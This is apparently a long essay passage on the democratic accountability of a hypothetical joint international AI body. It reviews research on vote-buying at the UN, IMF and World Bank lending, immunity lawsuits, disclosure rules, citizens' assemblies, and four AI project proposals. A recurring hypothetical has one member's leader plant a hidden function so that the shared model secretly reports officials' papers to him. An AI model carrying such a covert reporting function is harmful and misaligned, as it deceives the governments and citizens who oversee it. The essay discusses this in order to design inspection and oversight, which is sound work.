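Ten of the Security Council's fifteen seats go to countries that serve for two years and can't immediately stand again. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, Kuziemko and Werker (2006) used this rotation to look for signs that the United States buys votes. Using data from 1946 to 2001, they compared the American aid each developing country received while on the Council with what it received in other years, allowing for worldwide yearly changes and regional trends.

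Aid rose by an estimated 59% when a country joined the Council (the logarithm of aid rose by 0.466, and *e*^0.466 is about 1.59). The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 150%.

The variation between years is more convincing evidence than the average. The study sorted years by how many *New York Times* articles mentioned the Security Council. Temporary members got essentially no extra American aid in the quietest third of years, but nearly 170% more in the busiest third. Countries campaign for a seat years in advance and can't know whether a war will break out during their term, so luck largely decides who serves in a busy year. In 1990s dollars, a typical developing country on the Council could expect an extra $16 million a year from the United States, or $45 million in one of the busiest years.

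The timing of the aid also suggests that it was payment for votes. Aid was no higher than usual in the year before a country's election to the seat, rose in the year of the election and the two years of service, and then fell back almost to its old level. If the seat had simply drawn attention to the country's poverty, the extra aid would probably have lasted longer.

Some of the money seems to have come through the UN. Its development aid to temporary members rose by 8% on average, which is too small to distinguish from chance. In important years it rose by 53%. Of the five largest UN aid agencies, only UNICEF, the children's fund, showed a clear increase, of 63% in important years. Every director of UNICEF since 1947 had been American. Kuziemko and Werker caution that donors earmark some contributions for particular projects, so the United States may have been steering its own money rather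 than other countries'.

None of this proves that aid changed any vote. Nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the aid, and governments seldom put a resolution to a vote if they expect to lose. The 2003 resolution on invading Iraq, for example, was abandoned for this reason.

Bought votes would do a lot of damage on a small board. In the earlier voting example, each of the other four members had a 0.3 chance of missing the hidden function and voting with A. If A can also buy votes, the chance that the release passes becomes:

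| Votes required | No votes bought | One vote bought | Two votes bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 0.35 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Four of five | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| Five of five | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

A unanimity rule protects best, because A has to buy off everyone who has noticed. But B would be the hardest member to buy off, since B's own papers are at stake.

### When a legislature refuses to pay

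Foncillas, Kersting and Kilby (2026), in *Dirty Work and the Domestic Politics of Aid*, examined American aid and World Bank lending from 1961 to 2015 to learn when the American government pays for votes directly and when it uses an international organisation. Unlike Kuziemko and Werker, they used the votes that temporary Council members cast. In 161 cases a country never voted against the American position during a year on the Council, and in 183 it did so at least once.

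The table shows how much more money than usual the loyal voters received.

| Years | American aid | World Bank lending |
|---|---|---|
| All | 33% more | 49% more |
| President's party controlled both chambers of Congress | 62% more | 6% more (could be chance) |
| Opposition controlled at least one chamber | 3% more (could be chance) | 67% more |

The extra American aid went to countries that had usually sided with the United States, while the extra World Bank loans went to countries that hadn't. Foncillas and colleagues argue that a president, who needs Congress to approve aid, can use it to reward friends when his party controls Congress, and that otherwise he uses his influence at the World Bank, where payments to unfriendly governments also attract less notice. When Congress refused to fund a rescue of Mexico in 1995, for instance, the treasury secretary pressed the head of the IMF to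 double the IMF's loan.

Two checks support this interpretation. The study found no such pattern at the Islamic Development Bank or the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, where the United States has little influence. It found that when the US government was divided, governments cast about thirteen more votes against the American position in the Security Council, as they might if money had stopped going to friendly governments. But other things also change under divided government, and splitting 161 cases by party control leaves small groups. Only nine cases fell in years when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers.

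These results are some of the best statistical evidence for the fear that leaders use international bodies to get around opposition at home. Congress could stop the aid, but the president could still get money to the same kinds of voters through an organisation Congress did not control. A's leader might similarly use a joint AI body to obtain a surveillance tool that A's legislature had refused to fund. Other members could object, but the World Bank's other shareholders evidently did not prevent the extra loans, and the United States may have won some of them over by trading favours.

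American officials have become more open about such bargains. In July 2025 Mike Waltz, then the nominee for UN ambassador, told senators that African countries would have to side with Washington at the UN to keep receiving aid, according to Middle East Eye's *Trump's pick for UN ambassador says he'll use aid as 'leverage'* (2025).

Aid doesn't seem to buy general loyalty. With rare exceptions, the largest recipients of American aid vote against the United States most of the time at the UN, according to Schaefer and Kim (2024). Their paper, *Use U.S. Aid to Increase Support in the United Nations*, comes from the conservative Heritage Foundation and recommends tying aid more closely to votes. The voting pattern is compatible with the Security Council studies, because a government may sell one important vote and still oppose the United States on everything else. It also suggests that A would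 find it easier to win a single decision on an AI board than to control the board all the time.

### Who decides what the IMF lends

Copelovitch tested his argument about divided governments and staff freedom at the IMF on 197 short-term loans to 47 middle-income countries between 1984 and 2003.

IMF loan terms varied widely. Each member pays in a quota and can borrow in proportion to it, so the fairest way to compare loans is as a share of the quota. Uruguay borrowed 694% of its quota in 2002, while Russia borrowed 56% in 1999. Argentina's ten loans ranged from about 47% to 527%. The staff's desire for a bigger role, which public-choice economists expect, can't alone explain such differences among loans made at about the same time, because it should always have led them to favour large loans with many conditions.

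The loans better fitted Copelovitch's own explanation, which is that lending depends on how much the five largest shareholders care about a borrower and how much they disagree. He reaches the same conclusion in his 2010 book.

The statistics cover the loans but not the discussions behind them, so they are better evidence that divided or indifferent governments leave staff free to act than that staff misuse this freedom.

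*Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?* (Copelovitch and Powers, 2021) questions a related belief, that the United States can direct IMF money to its friends. It points out that most of the evidence depends on one measure of friendship, how similarly two countries vote in the UN General Assembly. Those votes are not binding, and they show which side a country is on but not how much it cares.

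For loans from 1981 to 2017, the correlation between a borrower's distance from the United States on this measure and the size of its loan was −0.07. Squaring the correlation shows that distance alone accounts for about half of one percent of the variation in loan size. The correlation between distance and the number and strictness of loan conditions was −0.03.

Copelovitch and Powers then measured closeness in two other ways, by shared treaties and by shared membership of international organisations. Some results reversed, with countries further from the United States more likely to start a new IMF programme and to get a larger one. Average closeness to all five large shareholders often explained lending just as well as closeness to the United States alone did. They conclude that American influence in the Fund is mixed at best, and depends on whether the other large shareholders have the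 same interests as the United States.

This evidence is fairly encouraging for a joint AI body with several strong members, but not conclusive. Countries that share many treaties with the United States may be richer and need fewer loans. Closeness to the United States is also a poor test of its influence if it sometimes uses the IMF to win over countries that aren't its friends, as Foncillas and colleagues found it does with the World Bank. A dominant member that paid off its opponents would appear in the data to have no influence.

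The 2021 paper also disputes Stone's view that a powerful state has more influence inside an organisation when it has attractive alternatives outside it. Copelovitch and Powers argue that other governments at the IMF tend to worry that the United States has not done enough with its own money before asking for the Fund's, so its ability to act alone gives them a reason to refuse. The same might happen in a joint AI body if A asked for extra computing power while its own data centres stood idle. But a member that could build a frontier model alone could still threaten to leave, and refusing its request would do little to counter that threat.

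### Europe's deficit rules

European Union governments have judged one another's budgets for more than twenty years and have been reluctant to punish. The rules limit each government's annual deficit to 3% of economic output and allow fines for euro countries that persistently exceed that limit. The European Commission, the EU's executive, investigates and makes recommendations to the member states' finance ministers.

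France and Germany broke the limit in 2002 and 2003, although Germany had been the main champion of the rules. In November 2003 the Commission recommended moving both countries a step closer to fines. The ministers did not reach the majority needed to do this and instead suspended the procedure, over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain. The EU's highest court annulled the suspension in 2004 but did not make the ministers adopt the Commission's recommendations. In 2005 the governments loosened the rules.

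This resembles the earlier bargains in which governments overlook each other's abuses, except that here the budget figures were public. Good information and a published standard were not enough to make governments judge each other strictly when they expected to be judged themselves. But there was also a reasonable case for leniency, since a fine increases a deficit and cutting spending in a weak economy can do harm.

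In 2011 the EU changed the voting rule so that a fine recommended by the Commission would take effect unless a large majority of ministers voted against it. If ministers with 40% of the votes wanted a fine and the other 60% didn't, the fine would fail under the old rule but stand under the new one. The change should have made it much harder for governments to protect one another.

It moved the leniency to an earlier stage, when the Commission makes its recommendation. In 2016 the Commission had grounds to fine Spain and Portugal but recommended a fine of zero, which the ministers let stand. That year its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said France had received leeway "because it is France". In 2024 the EU opened procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy, but by the end of 2025 it had never fined a government for an excessive deficit.

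Somebody still had to invoke the European rule, and the Commission depends on the goodwill of the governments it polices. Letting an AI model's approval lapse every six months would be stricter in this respect, because nobody would have to accuse A. But governments that relied on the model might come to treat the renewal vote as a formality.

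## What citizens lose: elections, courts, the press and public consent

European finance ministers were lenient about one another's deficits, but they did it in public, and voters who objected could vote them out. Citizens would know much less about a joint AI body, and if it harmed them, they would have trouble finding a court to hear the case. These losses matter less if the alternative is a classified national project, which citizens would also be much less able to hold to account than a democratic government normally is.

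### From a ballot to a board vote

Suppose a voter in country B learns that the joint body trains models on citizens' medical records, and she wants it to stop. She can vote for a party that agrees with her, but that party has to win office and then care enough about the issue to instruct B's representative on the board, probably an official she has never heard of. He has one vote in five, so he needs two allies, and even then the change depends on the director obeying the board. If the project were national, the new government would own it and could give the order itself.

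She would also find it hard to know whom to blame. Suppose the board's five governments vote in secret on whether to release a dangerous model, and each is as likely to vote for it as against it. The votes can fall in 32 equally likely ways. If three votes are enough, the release passes in 16 of them, and her government votes for it in 11 of those 16. Learning that the model was released should therefore raise her estimate of the chance that her government voted for it from 50% to 69%.

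The table gives the same calculation for other cases. For repairs, it assumes that each government votes in favour with probability 0.9.

| What the voter learns | Votes required | Chance that her government voted the wrong way, before she knew the result | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board released a dangerous model | Three of five | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| The board released a dangerous model | Five of five | 0.50 | 1 |
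| A repair failed | Three of five | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| A repair failed | Five of five | 0.10 | 0.24 |

When all five ministers must agree, a voter knows that each of them approved any release, but she can't easily tell who blocked a repair because each minister can blame the other four. Publishing the votes would remove this doubt. Parliaments can also recover some control by binding their ministers before a vote, as the Danish parliament's European affairs committee does.

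Even a well-informed voter can help remove only her own government, which leaves the other four votes on the board unchanged. An election can take a country out of an organisation more easily than it can change what the organisation does. The British voted to leave the European Union in June 2016 and left in January 2020. The United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, a year after President Trump ordered the withdrawal. If B left a joint AI body, it would lose access to the training records while A kept running the models.

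The same durability could protect people from a newly elected leader who wanted to use the models against his opponents, whereas he would take control of a national project on his first day in office.

### Cholera in Haiti

International organisations usually have immunity, which means nobody can sue them in a national court without their consent. Without immunity, judges in the country that hosted a joint AI body could order it to hand over records or stop a training run, which would give the host power over it that no other member had. But immunity also prevents people outside the organisation from suing it in a national court if it harms them, unless it agrees to be sued.

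In October 2010 cholera broke out in Haiti. *Access to Justice for Victims of Cholera in Haiti* reports that studies identified a UN base as the most likely source. Peacekeepers had arrived there from Nepal, where the disease was common. Victims said that the UN had not tested the peacekeepers and had let sewage from the base run into a tributary of the country's main river. According to the U.S. government's filing in *LaVenture et al v. United Nations et al*, the victims put the toll at about 9,000 dead and 700,000 injured.

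The UN's agreement with Haiti promised a commission to hear claims, but nobody set one up. Lawyers took 5,000 claims to the UN in 2011, and in 2013 its legal office rejected them as "not receivable". The victims then sued in New York.

The victims relied on two parts of the treaty on the UN's privileges. One gives the UN immunity from every form of legal process unless it expressly waives that immunity. The other obliges the UN to provide some way of settling private disputes. The victims argued that the UN could not claim immunity while ignoring this duty. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), the Second Circuit disagreed. The treaty mentions only one exception to immunity, an express waiver, and the court read this as excluding any other. It also found no wording that made immunity depend on settling claims.

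The UN never appeared in court. The American government argued for the UN's immunity, and the Second Circuit gave the government's reading of the treaty "great weight". This is an awkward precedent for a joint AI body with its computers in country A. If A's leader had ordered the hidden function, his government's lawyers could argue in A's courts that the body is immune from any suit over it.

The UN had said repeatedly that it would accept liability for damage its peacekeepers caused outside operational necessity. In *LaVenture et al v. United Nations*, a second group of victims argued that the UN had waived its immunity by making these promises, but they also lost.

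Publicity achieved more than the lawsuits. In August 2016, after a scathing report by one of its own human rights experts, the UN admitted a role in the outbreak. Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon apologised that December and announced a $400 million plan for Haiti. By 2020, governments had contributed only about a twentieth of the money.

### Suing a member instead

The families of those killed at Srebrenica also failed in their case against the UN, but they had some success against the Netherlands, a UN member. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces overran the town, which the UN had declared a safe area under the protection of Dutch peacekeepers, and murdered about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. Relatives sued both the UN and the Netherlands in Dutch courts. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the UN's immunity in 2012, and the European Court of Human Rights agreed the next year, even though the families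 had no other way to pursue the UN.

The Dutch state could not claim immunity in its own courts. In 2013 the Supreme Court held it responsible for the deaths of three men whom Dutch soldiers had made leave their compound. The soldiers had served under the UN flag, but the Netherlands had also controlled what they did during the evacuation. In 2019 the court held the state liable for 10% of the losses suffered by relatives of about 350 other men who had been in the compound, because it estimated that the men would have had a 10% chance of survival if they had been allowed to stay.

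By this reasoning, a citizen might be able to sue country B over what its engineer did while on loan to a joint AI body, if B kept control of her work. Putting her on the body's payroll, as the UN did with its later inspectors in Iraq, would make such a claim much harder. A citizen of B would have even less chance of suing A, because foreign states have their own immunity in B's courts.

### Two cases in which judges went further

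Fishermen and farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat brought the most important American case on immunity. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to private companies, had lent $450 million for a coal power station. The villagers said the plant had ruined their water and fishing grounds, and that the IFC had failed to enforce the loan's environmental conditions.

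American law gives international organisations the same immunity as foreign governments. That immunity was almost complete when Congress passed the law in 1945, but since 1976 people have been able to sue foreign governments over some commercial activities. In 2019 the Supreme Court decided by 7 votes to 1 that international organisations now have only this narrower immunity, according to Kim (2019) in *The Supreme Court Rules in Jam v. International Finance Corporation*. The decision overturned decades of precedent (Perkins and Pei, 2019, *Jam v. International Finance Corp*).

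The villagers still lost, because the lower courts again found the IFC immune when the case returned to them (D.C. Circuit, 2021). An American court can hear such a claim only if its core is commercial activity in the United States. The judges held that the IFC's lending decisions in Washington were not the core of a complaint about a power station in India (Jones Day, *D.C. Circuit Holds International Finance Corporation Immune From Suit*, 2021). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in April 2022 (SCOTUSblog, *Jam v. International Finance Corporation*), by which time the villagers had spent seven years in court without a trial.

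A joint AI body that sold its models to businesses might face some lawsuits in the United States under the 2019 ruling. But a court would probably not treat secretly copying a ministry's papers as commercial activity, because it is espionage. Members could write full immunity into the founding treaty, as the UN's members did, or waive immunity for particular claims, such as those of people whose data the body had misused.

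European judges had more effect in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman. In October 2001 a Security Council committee put him on a list of suspected supporters of terrorism, and the European Union froze his assets. *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik, 2009) observed that the committee worked in private and that the people it listed had none of the usual legal safeguards. About 450 people and organisations in Europe had lost access to their money under such measures.

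In 2008 the EU's highest court annulled the European regulation as it applied to Kadi, because he had never been able to see or answer the evidence. The EU listed him again, and he won a second case. In 2009, with the UN's sanctions lists being challenged in several courts, the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list that included Kadi. The UN removed him in October 2012, and the EU's highest court upheld his second win in 2013.

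Kadi won because the UN couldn't freeze a European bank account by itself. It needed an EU law, and European judges could strike down that law without claiming any power over the UN. Citizens could use the same approach wherever a joint AI body needed a national law or agency to carry out its decisions. B's courts might forbid B's tax office to use a model that nobody could examine, but they could do nothing about a hidden function that needed no help from B's law, or about a model running in A. Kadi also knew that he was on a list. Officials whose papers were secretly sent to A's leader wouldn't know it, so they would have no reason to go to court.

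### Asking for documents

The American Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for records. The agency normally has twenty working days to answer. If it refuses, the requester can sue, and a judge can read the documents in private and order their release. Classified records are exempt, which is why the government could withhold its framework for testing AI models. A judge can still examine whether officials classified the records properly.

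International organisations mostly write their own disclosure rules and review their own refusals to release documents. The World Bank has one of the better policies. Since 2010 it has treated documents as public unless they fall under one of ten exceptions, and a small panel of outside experts hears some appeals. But the exceptions cover internal deliberations and anything a government supplied in confidence, and no court can overrule the Bank. NATO, which resembles a secret AI body more closely, releases its documents only when its members agree.

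Sharing a secret with foreign governments can also weaken citizens' rights at home. American rules presume that unauthorised release of a foreign government's information would damage national security. A journalist might therefore have a better chance of getting a safety report from a national project than of getting the same report from a joint body's files in Washington.

The European Union is an exception among international bodies because citizens have a legal right to many of its documents and can go to court over a refusal. Even there, a foreign partner can block access. Under an agreement with the EU, the United States gets data on European bank transfers to trace terrorist money. In 2014 the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, who had the legal power to inspect EU documents, tried to read a report on whether the EU's police agency was following the agreement's privacy rules. The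 agency refused to show it to her because the United States had not consented.

Reporters covering a joint body would have one advantage, because each of its five member countries has its own secrecy laws and a story blocked in one might be published in another. In July 2013 the British government pressed The Guardian into destroying the computers in London that held Edward Snowden's files, but the newspaper had copies in New York and went on publishing there. An engineer who went to reporters would need the founding treaty to protect her in every member country, since her own country's whistleblower law might apply only at home.

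### Can an international organisation be democratic?

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought these losses were unavoidable. In *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), he argued that an international organisation is not a democracy and probably can't become one. His main argument was based on how hard it is for citizens to control important foreign policy decisions, even in democratic countries. Experts and officials usually decide, and the public has real influence only when an issue affects many people badly enough to rouse them, as the Vietnam War did. Dahl saw no reason why citizens of several countries, trying to control an international organisation together, should do better than citizens who share a government, a press and political parties.

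An international body's size weakens democratic control further, because each person's vote counts for less as the number of voters grows. People in different countries are also less willing to accept a loss for one another's sake. Dahl regarded international organisations as systems of bargaining among officials. He argued that countries should acknowledge the loss of democracy as a disadvantage of these organisations, but he did not conclude that they should stay out of them.

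His premise also weakens the democratic case for a secret national project. If citizens barely control foreign policy they can read about, they control even less of a project they aren't allowed to know exists. Moving the project to a joint body would then still reduce their control, but from an already low level.

Moravcsik (2004) made this point more generally in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?* He argued that an international organisation deserves the benefit of the doubt if it does about as well as the national system it partly replaces. Critics instead compare international organisations with an ideal democracy, in which everyone is well informed and takes part. In practice, citizens have little time for politics, and democracies leave many decisions to courts, central banks and expert agencies. Moravcsik thought the European Union passed his test, but he warned against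 assuming that other organisations would.

Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik went further, arguing that international organisations can make democracy at home work better. The 2007 draft of *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* first sets out the usual defence that member governments control these organisations, parliaments approved their treaties, and countries can leave. On this view, each country trades some control over its own policy for some control over the policies of others. The published article adds three benefits within each country.

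International rules can restrain special interests. In 1930 members of Congress traded favours and raised American tariffs to record levels. A few protected industries gained a lot, while millions of consumers each lost too little to have a reason to organise. Later trade agreements gave exporters a reason to oppose tariffs, because foreign countries would open their markets only if America opened its own.

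International courts can also protect minorities. When the article was written, the European Court of Human Rights had issued more than 8,000 judgments since 1960, and the complainant had won in 80% of them. The cases included torture in Northern Ireland and the jailing of journalists in Turkey.

The third benefit is better information. Keohane and colleagues think outside criticism may be most valuable when a security threat has silenced critics at home, though governments are also most tempted to ignore it then. They cite the UN inspectors' reports before the invasion of Iraq. This is the strongest part of their case for a joint AI body, because fear of a foreign rival would be the main reason for keeping a national project secret.

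Keohane and colleagues' argument doesn't extend easily to an organisation that works in secret. They concede that international bodies sometimes make bad decisions, but reply that public protest can correct them. In 1991, a trade panel ruled against an American law that protected dolphins from tuna nets. Environmentalists could protest because they knew about the ruling, and they objected so strongly that nobody carried it out. Keohane and colleagues also say they are not recommending rule by unaccountable experts in institutions that nobody can see into. They expressly leave aside whether powerful countries dominate weak ones, so their article doesn't address the problem of a dominant member.

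### The dissent

Gartzke and Naoi (2011), in *Multilateralism and Democracy*, argue that representation is what makes a government democratic, so its loss should not be treated as just one drawback among several to weigh against the benefits. Good policy and fair treatment of minorities are valuable, but a government can provide both without being a democracy. Anyone who wants to reduce representation should therefore have to prove that the benefits outweigh the loss and that nothing less drastic would achieve them.

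Gartzke and Naoi also doubt the benefits. They argue that interest groups that have captured a national government will try to capture an international organisation too, once it has enough power to be worth it. They cite research showing that contributions from private financial institutions heavily influenced how American legislators voted on IMF funding. Voters can at least punish a corrupt politician at home, but most international organisations hold no competitive elections.

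The criticism of the trade example is particularly effective. The 1934 law that began to bring American tariffs down was an ordinary domestic statute. It let the president make agreements with one country at a time. Its supporters wanted to help exporters, and consumers gained as a by-product.

According to Gartzke and Naoi, an international organisation run by government appointees will hardly discipline those governments, but no elected person controls one that is independent of them. In a joint AI body whose members distrust each other, this dilemma would matter mostly for abuses that suit them all, such as tracking journalists.

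Gartzke and Naoi are right about the burden of proof, but it also falls on supporters of a classified national project, who should have to show that a less secret arrangement wouldn't be enough.

### What a secret national project leaves

Citizens do no better in court against a secret national programme if the government can keep the evidence out. At the end of 2003, police in Macedonia mistook Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen on holiday there, for a terrorist suspect. They handed him to the CIA, which held him in Afghanistan for months. He sued in the United States, but the courts dismissed his case in 2006 and 2007 on the grounds that hearing it would expose state secrets. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ordered Macedonia to pay him €60,000. An international court thus gave him a remedy that American courts had refused, but it had no jurisdiction over the United States, which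 had played the larger part in the abuse.

Other people lose in court because they can't show that a programme affected them. In February 2013, in *Clapper v. Amnesty International*, the US Supreme Court voted 5 to 4 to dismiss a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and human rights groups who brought it couldn't prove that the government was likely to intercept their calls.

El-Masri's case also shows that a national project is barely accountable to foreigners. About 96% of the world's people are not American and have never had a vote on an American weapon or surveillance programme, however much it affected them. A joint body would give some of them a government on the board. It would not help people in countries left outside, and it would do little for those whose rulers don't hold free elections.

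A great advantage of a national project is that voters can identify the government that owns it and vote that government out. The United States closed the CIA's prisons two days after a new president took office. A joint body's policy might not change until several countries had changed governments.

On the other hand, an abuse in a joint body may be harder to keep secret when governments change, because a new government often has reason to publish files that embarrass its predecessor. If each of five members has a one-in-four chance of changing its government in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 0.76, compared with 0.25 for a single country. This advantage disappears if the treaty forbids members to release anything without the consent of the rest.

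### Would people accept the exchange?

People seem to care about both how an international organisation decides and what it achieves. In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg ran a survey experiment in four countries on different continents. They described organisations as more or less open to participation, expert or effective, for example, and asked people how much confidence they had in them. Features of both procedure and performance affected confidence, but more of them mattered for economic organisations than for security ones.

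A joint AI body therefore probably couldn't win people over by results alone. But the experiment measured reactions to short descriptions, and people may judge a real organisation mainly by whether they trust the governments behind it.

People don't necessarily prefer institutions they elect. Keohane and colleagues cite polls from rich democracies in which courts, bureaucracies and armed forces were more popular than legislatures. They also cite evidence that people trust international aid agencies more than their own government's aid programmes. Gartzke and Naoi reply that this evidence concerns what people believe, and that studies have not found international aid to be less political.

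Recent American polls on AI mostly ask how fast it should go. In five national polls from 2026, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 57% wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause, and complains that a few executives and officials are deciding in private. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, points out that it is still an open question which authority should regulate AI.

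In a survey of 25 countries published in October 2025, the Pew Research Center came closer to that question by asking people whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55% trusted their own government, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own government and 47% did not.

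These figures suggest that people don't object to an international regulator in itself, since they trusted the EU almost as much as national governments. They also suggest that people would trust a body less if the United States or China dominated it. A body that included both countries might earn more trust than either one alone, because each would check the other, or it might earn less, because people distrusted both. Pew asked only about regulation, and people might feel differently about an organisation that built the most powerful systems itself. Neither Pew nor the American pollsters asked whether people would give up some control through elections and courts in return for closer supervision by foreign governments.

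### Complaint panels

If citizens can't sue a joint AI body, its members could give them somewhere else to complain. The World Bank created its Inspection Panel in 1993, after protests over a dam in India and pressure from the US Congress, which controlled part of the Bank's funding. Two or more people who say a project has harmed them can ask the panel's three independent experts to investigate whether the Bank broke its own rules. The panel reports to the Bank's board and can't award compensation or stop a project.

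The villagers in Gujarat had complained to a similar office at the IFC before they went to court. In 2013 that office found serious faults in how the IFC had supervised the power station, but the IFC's management rejected much of its report. The villagers sued because winning their complaint had changed little.

The ombudsperson for the UN terrorism list has more power. Since 2011, a name the ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after sixty days unless all fifteen governments on the committee agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Security Council. A single government friendly to the accuser can no longer keep someone on the list by objecting, but it can send the case to the Council, where the five permanent members have vetoes.

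An AI complaints office could work the same way. If it found that a model had misused people's data, the body would have to withdraw the model unless the whole board voted to keep it. To deal with hidden functions, the office would also need the right to open its own investigations, and staff who could examine a model.

### An assembly of legislators

The European Parliament is the most powerful elected assembly in any international organisation. In February 2010 it voted 378 to 196 to reject the first agreement on giving the United States bank-transfer data, although the EU's governments had already signed it. The governments had to negotiate a new version with somewhat stronger privacy rules, which the Parliament approved that July. Elected members had overruled their own governments and their strongest ally on a secret security programme. But four years later, the EU's ombudsman still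 couldn't read the report on how the agreement was working.

Only about half of eligible voters take part in European Parliament elections, and many use them to judge their national government. An elected assembly for a joint AI body would attract even less attention, and it would be impossible if some member states didn't allow free elections.

An assembly of national legislators would be easier to set up. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has one with very little formal power. After reports of secret CIA prisons in Europe, the assembly asked Dick Marty, a Swiss senator, to investigate. He couldn't compel anyone to testify, but drawing on flight records and confidential sources, he concluded in 2007 that Poland and Romania had hosted such prisons. Both governments denied it, but in 2014 the European Court of Human Rights found that Poland had hosted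 one.

Marty's investigation is some of the best evidence that legislators from several countries can expose what a dominant power and its partners want to hide. But aircraft leave records with many airports and agencies, whereas a joint AI body might hold every record of a training run. An assembly of legislators overseeing that body would therefore need a treaty right to see its documents and question its staff.

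### A duty to publish

Members could also commit in advance to publishing information such as votes, budgets, safety rules and the number of halted training runs. Much would depend on how many governments must object to block a release. Suppose each of five governments has a 0.3 chance of objecting to the release of a document, independently of the others. If any one of them can block it, the probability of release is 0.7⁵, or 0.17. If blocking it takes at least three objections, the probability is 0.84. A national project whose single government has the same chance of objecting would release the document with probability 0.70.

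Depending on one line in its rules, a joint body could therefore be much more secretive than a national project or somewhat more open. In practice, governments would probably object to the same documents, which would bring the three figures closer together. Security services would also insist on a veto over anything they supplied, and might withhold information without one.

### A citizens' assembly

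*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes a more ambitious substitute, a global citizens' assembly independent of both governments and AI companies. In a citizens' assembly, ordinary people chosen by lottery to reflect the population hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. Ireland and France have held them on subjects such as abortion and climate change.

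Landemore, a political theorist, and Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want it to help rivals slow down together. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a story from Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and settles for a hare only if he stops trusting the others. Suppose a share of the stag is worth 10, a hare is worth 4 and a failed hunt is worth nothing. With two hunters, each should stay at his post if he thinks there is at least a 40% chance that the other will. Raising his estimate from 30% to 50% would change his decision without anyone forcing him.

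On this view, rivals need a way to check one another's conduct and a witness they all believe. Landemore and Tang doubt that evaluators can be that witness if AI companies hire them and set the risk thresholds. An assembly with members from every region would have no company or government to please. But it would depend on experts for its facts, so a government that distrusted the experts would have little reason to believe the assembly.

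In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore describes how a worldwide process might work. AI models would first consult a huge number of people and draft a statement of what those people want from AI, which could take only months. People would then discuss the draft with one another online. Local and national assemblies would follow, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would finally approve, change or replace the text.

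Smaller versions of the early steps exist. In 2022, for example, Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. But Landemore admits that the first step would rely on the companies the public is supposed to judge, and that their models' values can be more extreme than those of people in any country. The final text would have no legal force. She hopes it would gain influence over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, which is slow for a technology that changes every few months.

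The campaign Citizens' Track on AI has a nearer goal of making such assemblies part of the UN's discussions on AI. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a narrower role, in which an assembly could agree before an emergency on what officials may do during one and judge afterwards whether they kept within those limits. For a joint AI body, it might decide in advance that no model may secretly report to any government. The assembly's members couldn't find secret reporting themselves, but if B's engineer found it, they could tell the public which rule the body had broken, and they would have no government's interests to defend.

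## Proposed AI bodies and the first experience of outside monitors

Complaint panels and citizens' assemblies can restrain a joint AI body only if its rules let someone inspect and stop its work. Four published proposals are detailed enough to compare on this point. They differ most in how far they would restrain the strongest member, and all give citizens a small role.

### Four designs

Forethought proposes an AI project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation in which the United States initially held most of the votes. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and other countries, including China, could buy in later. Members would need the project's permission to train any model of their own using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations.

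*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American company with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into a laboratory funded by both governments. The laboratory would build one model and adapt it into two versions, one for each country's politics and values. The countries would split the computing power for running the models about equally.

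*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments stop the race altogether. Its draft agreement would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit some 2025 models exceeded. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would oversee a technical body that tracks AI chips and monitors data centres.

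Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He thinks adversaries would be unlikely to join.

| Proposal | Who could inspect | Who could halt the work | What outsiders would learn | Lawsuits and complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | The project could check large training runs outside it; members have no stated right to inspect the project | Founders' leaders, with switches | No rule | No rule |
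| Goldstein and Salib | No rule, though researchers from both countries would work together | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Scher and colleagues | American and Chinese inspectors | Either country's inspectors before a run, and the technical body during it | Findings go to the two governments | Protection and asylum for whistleblowers; a process for disputes between governments |
| Belfield | American security agencies, and perhaps an international agency | The United States; allies could only withdraw | Adversaries might see edited test results | Oversight by Congress and the courts |

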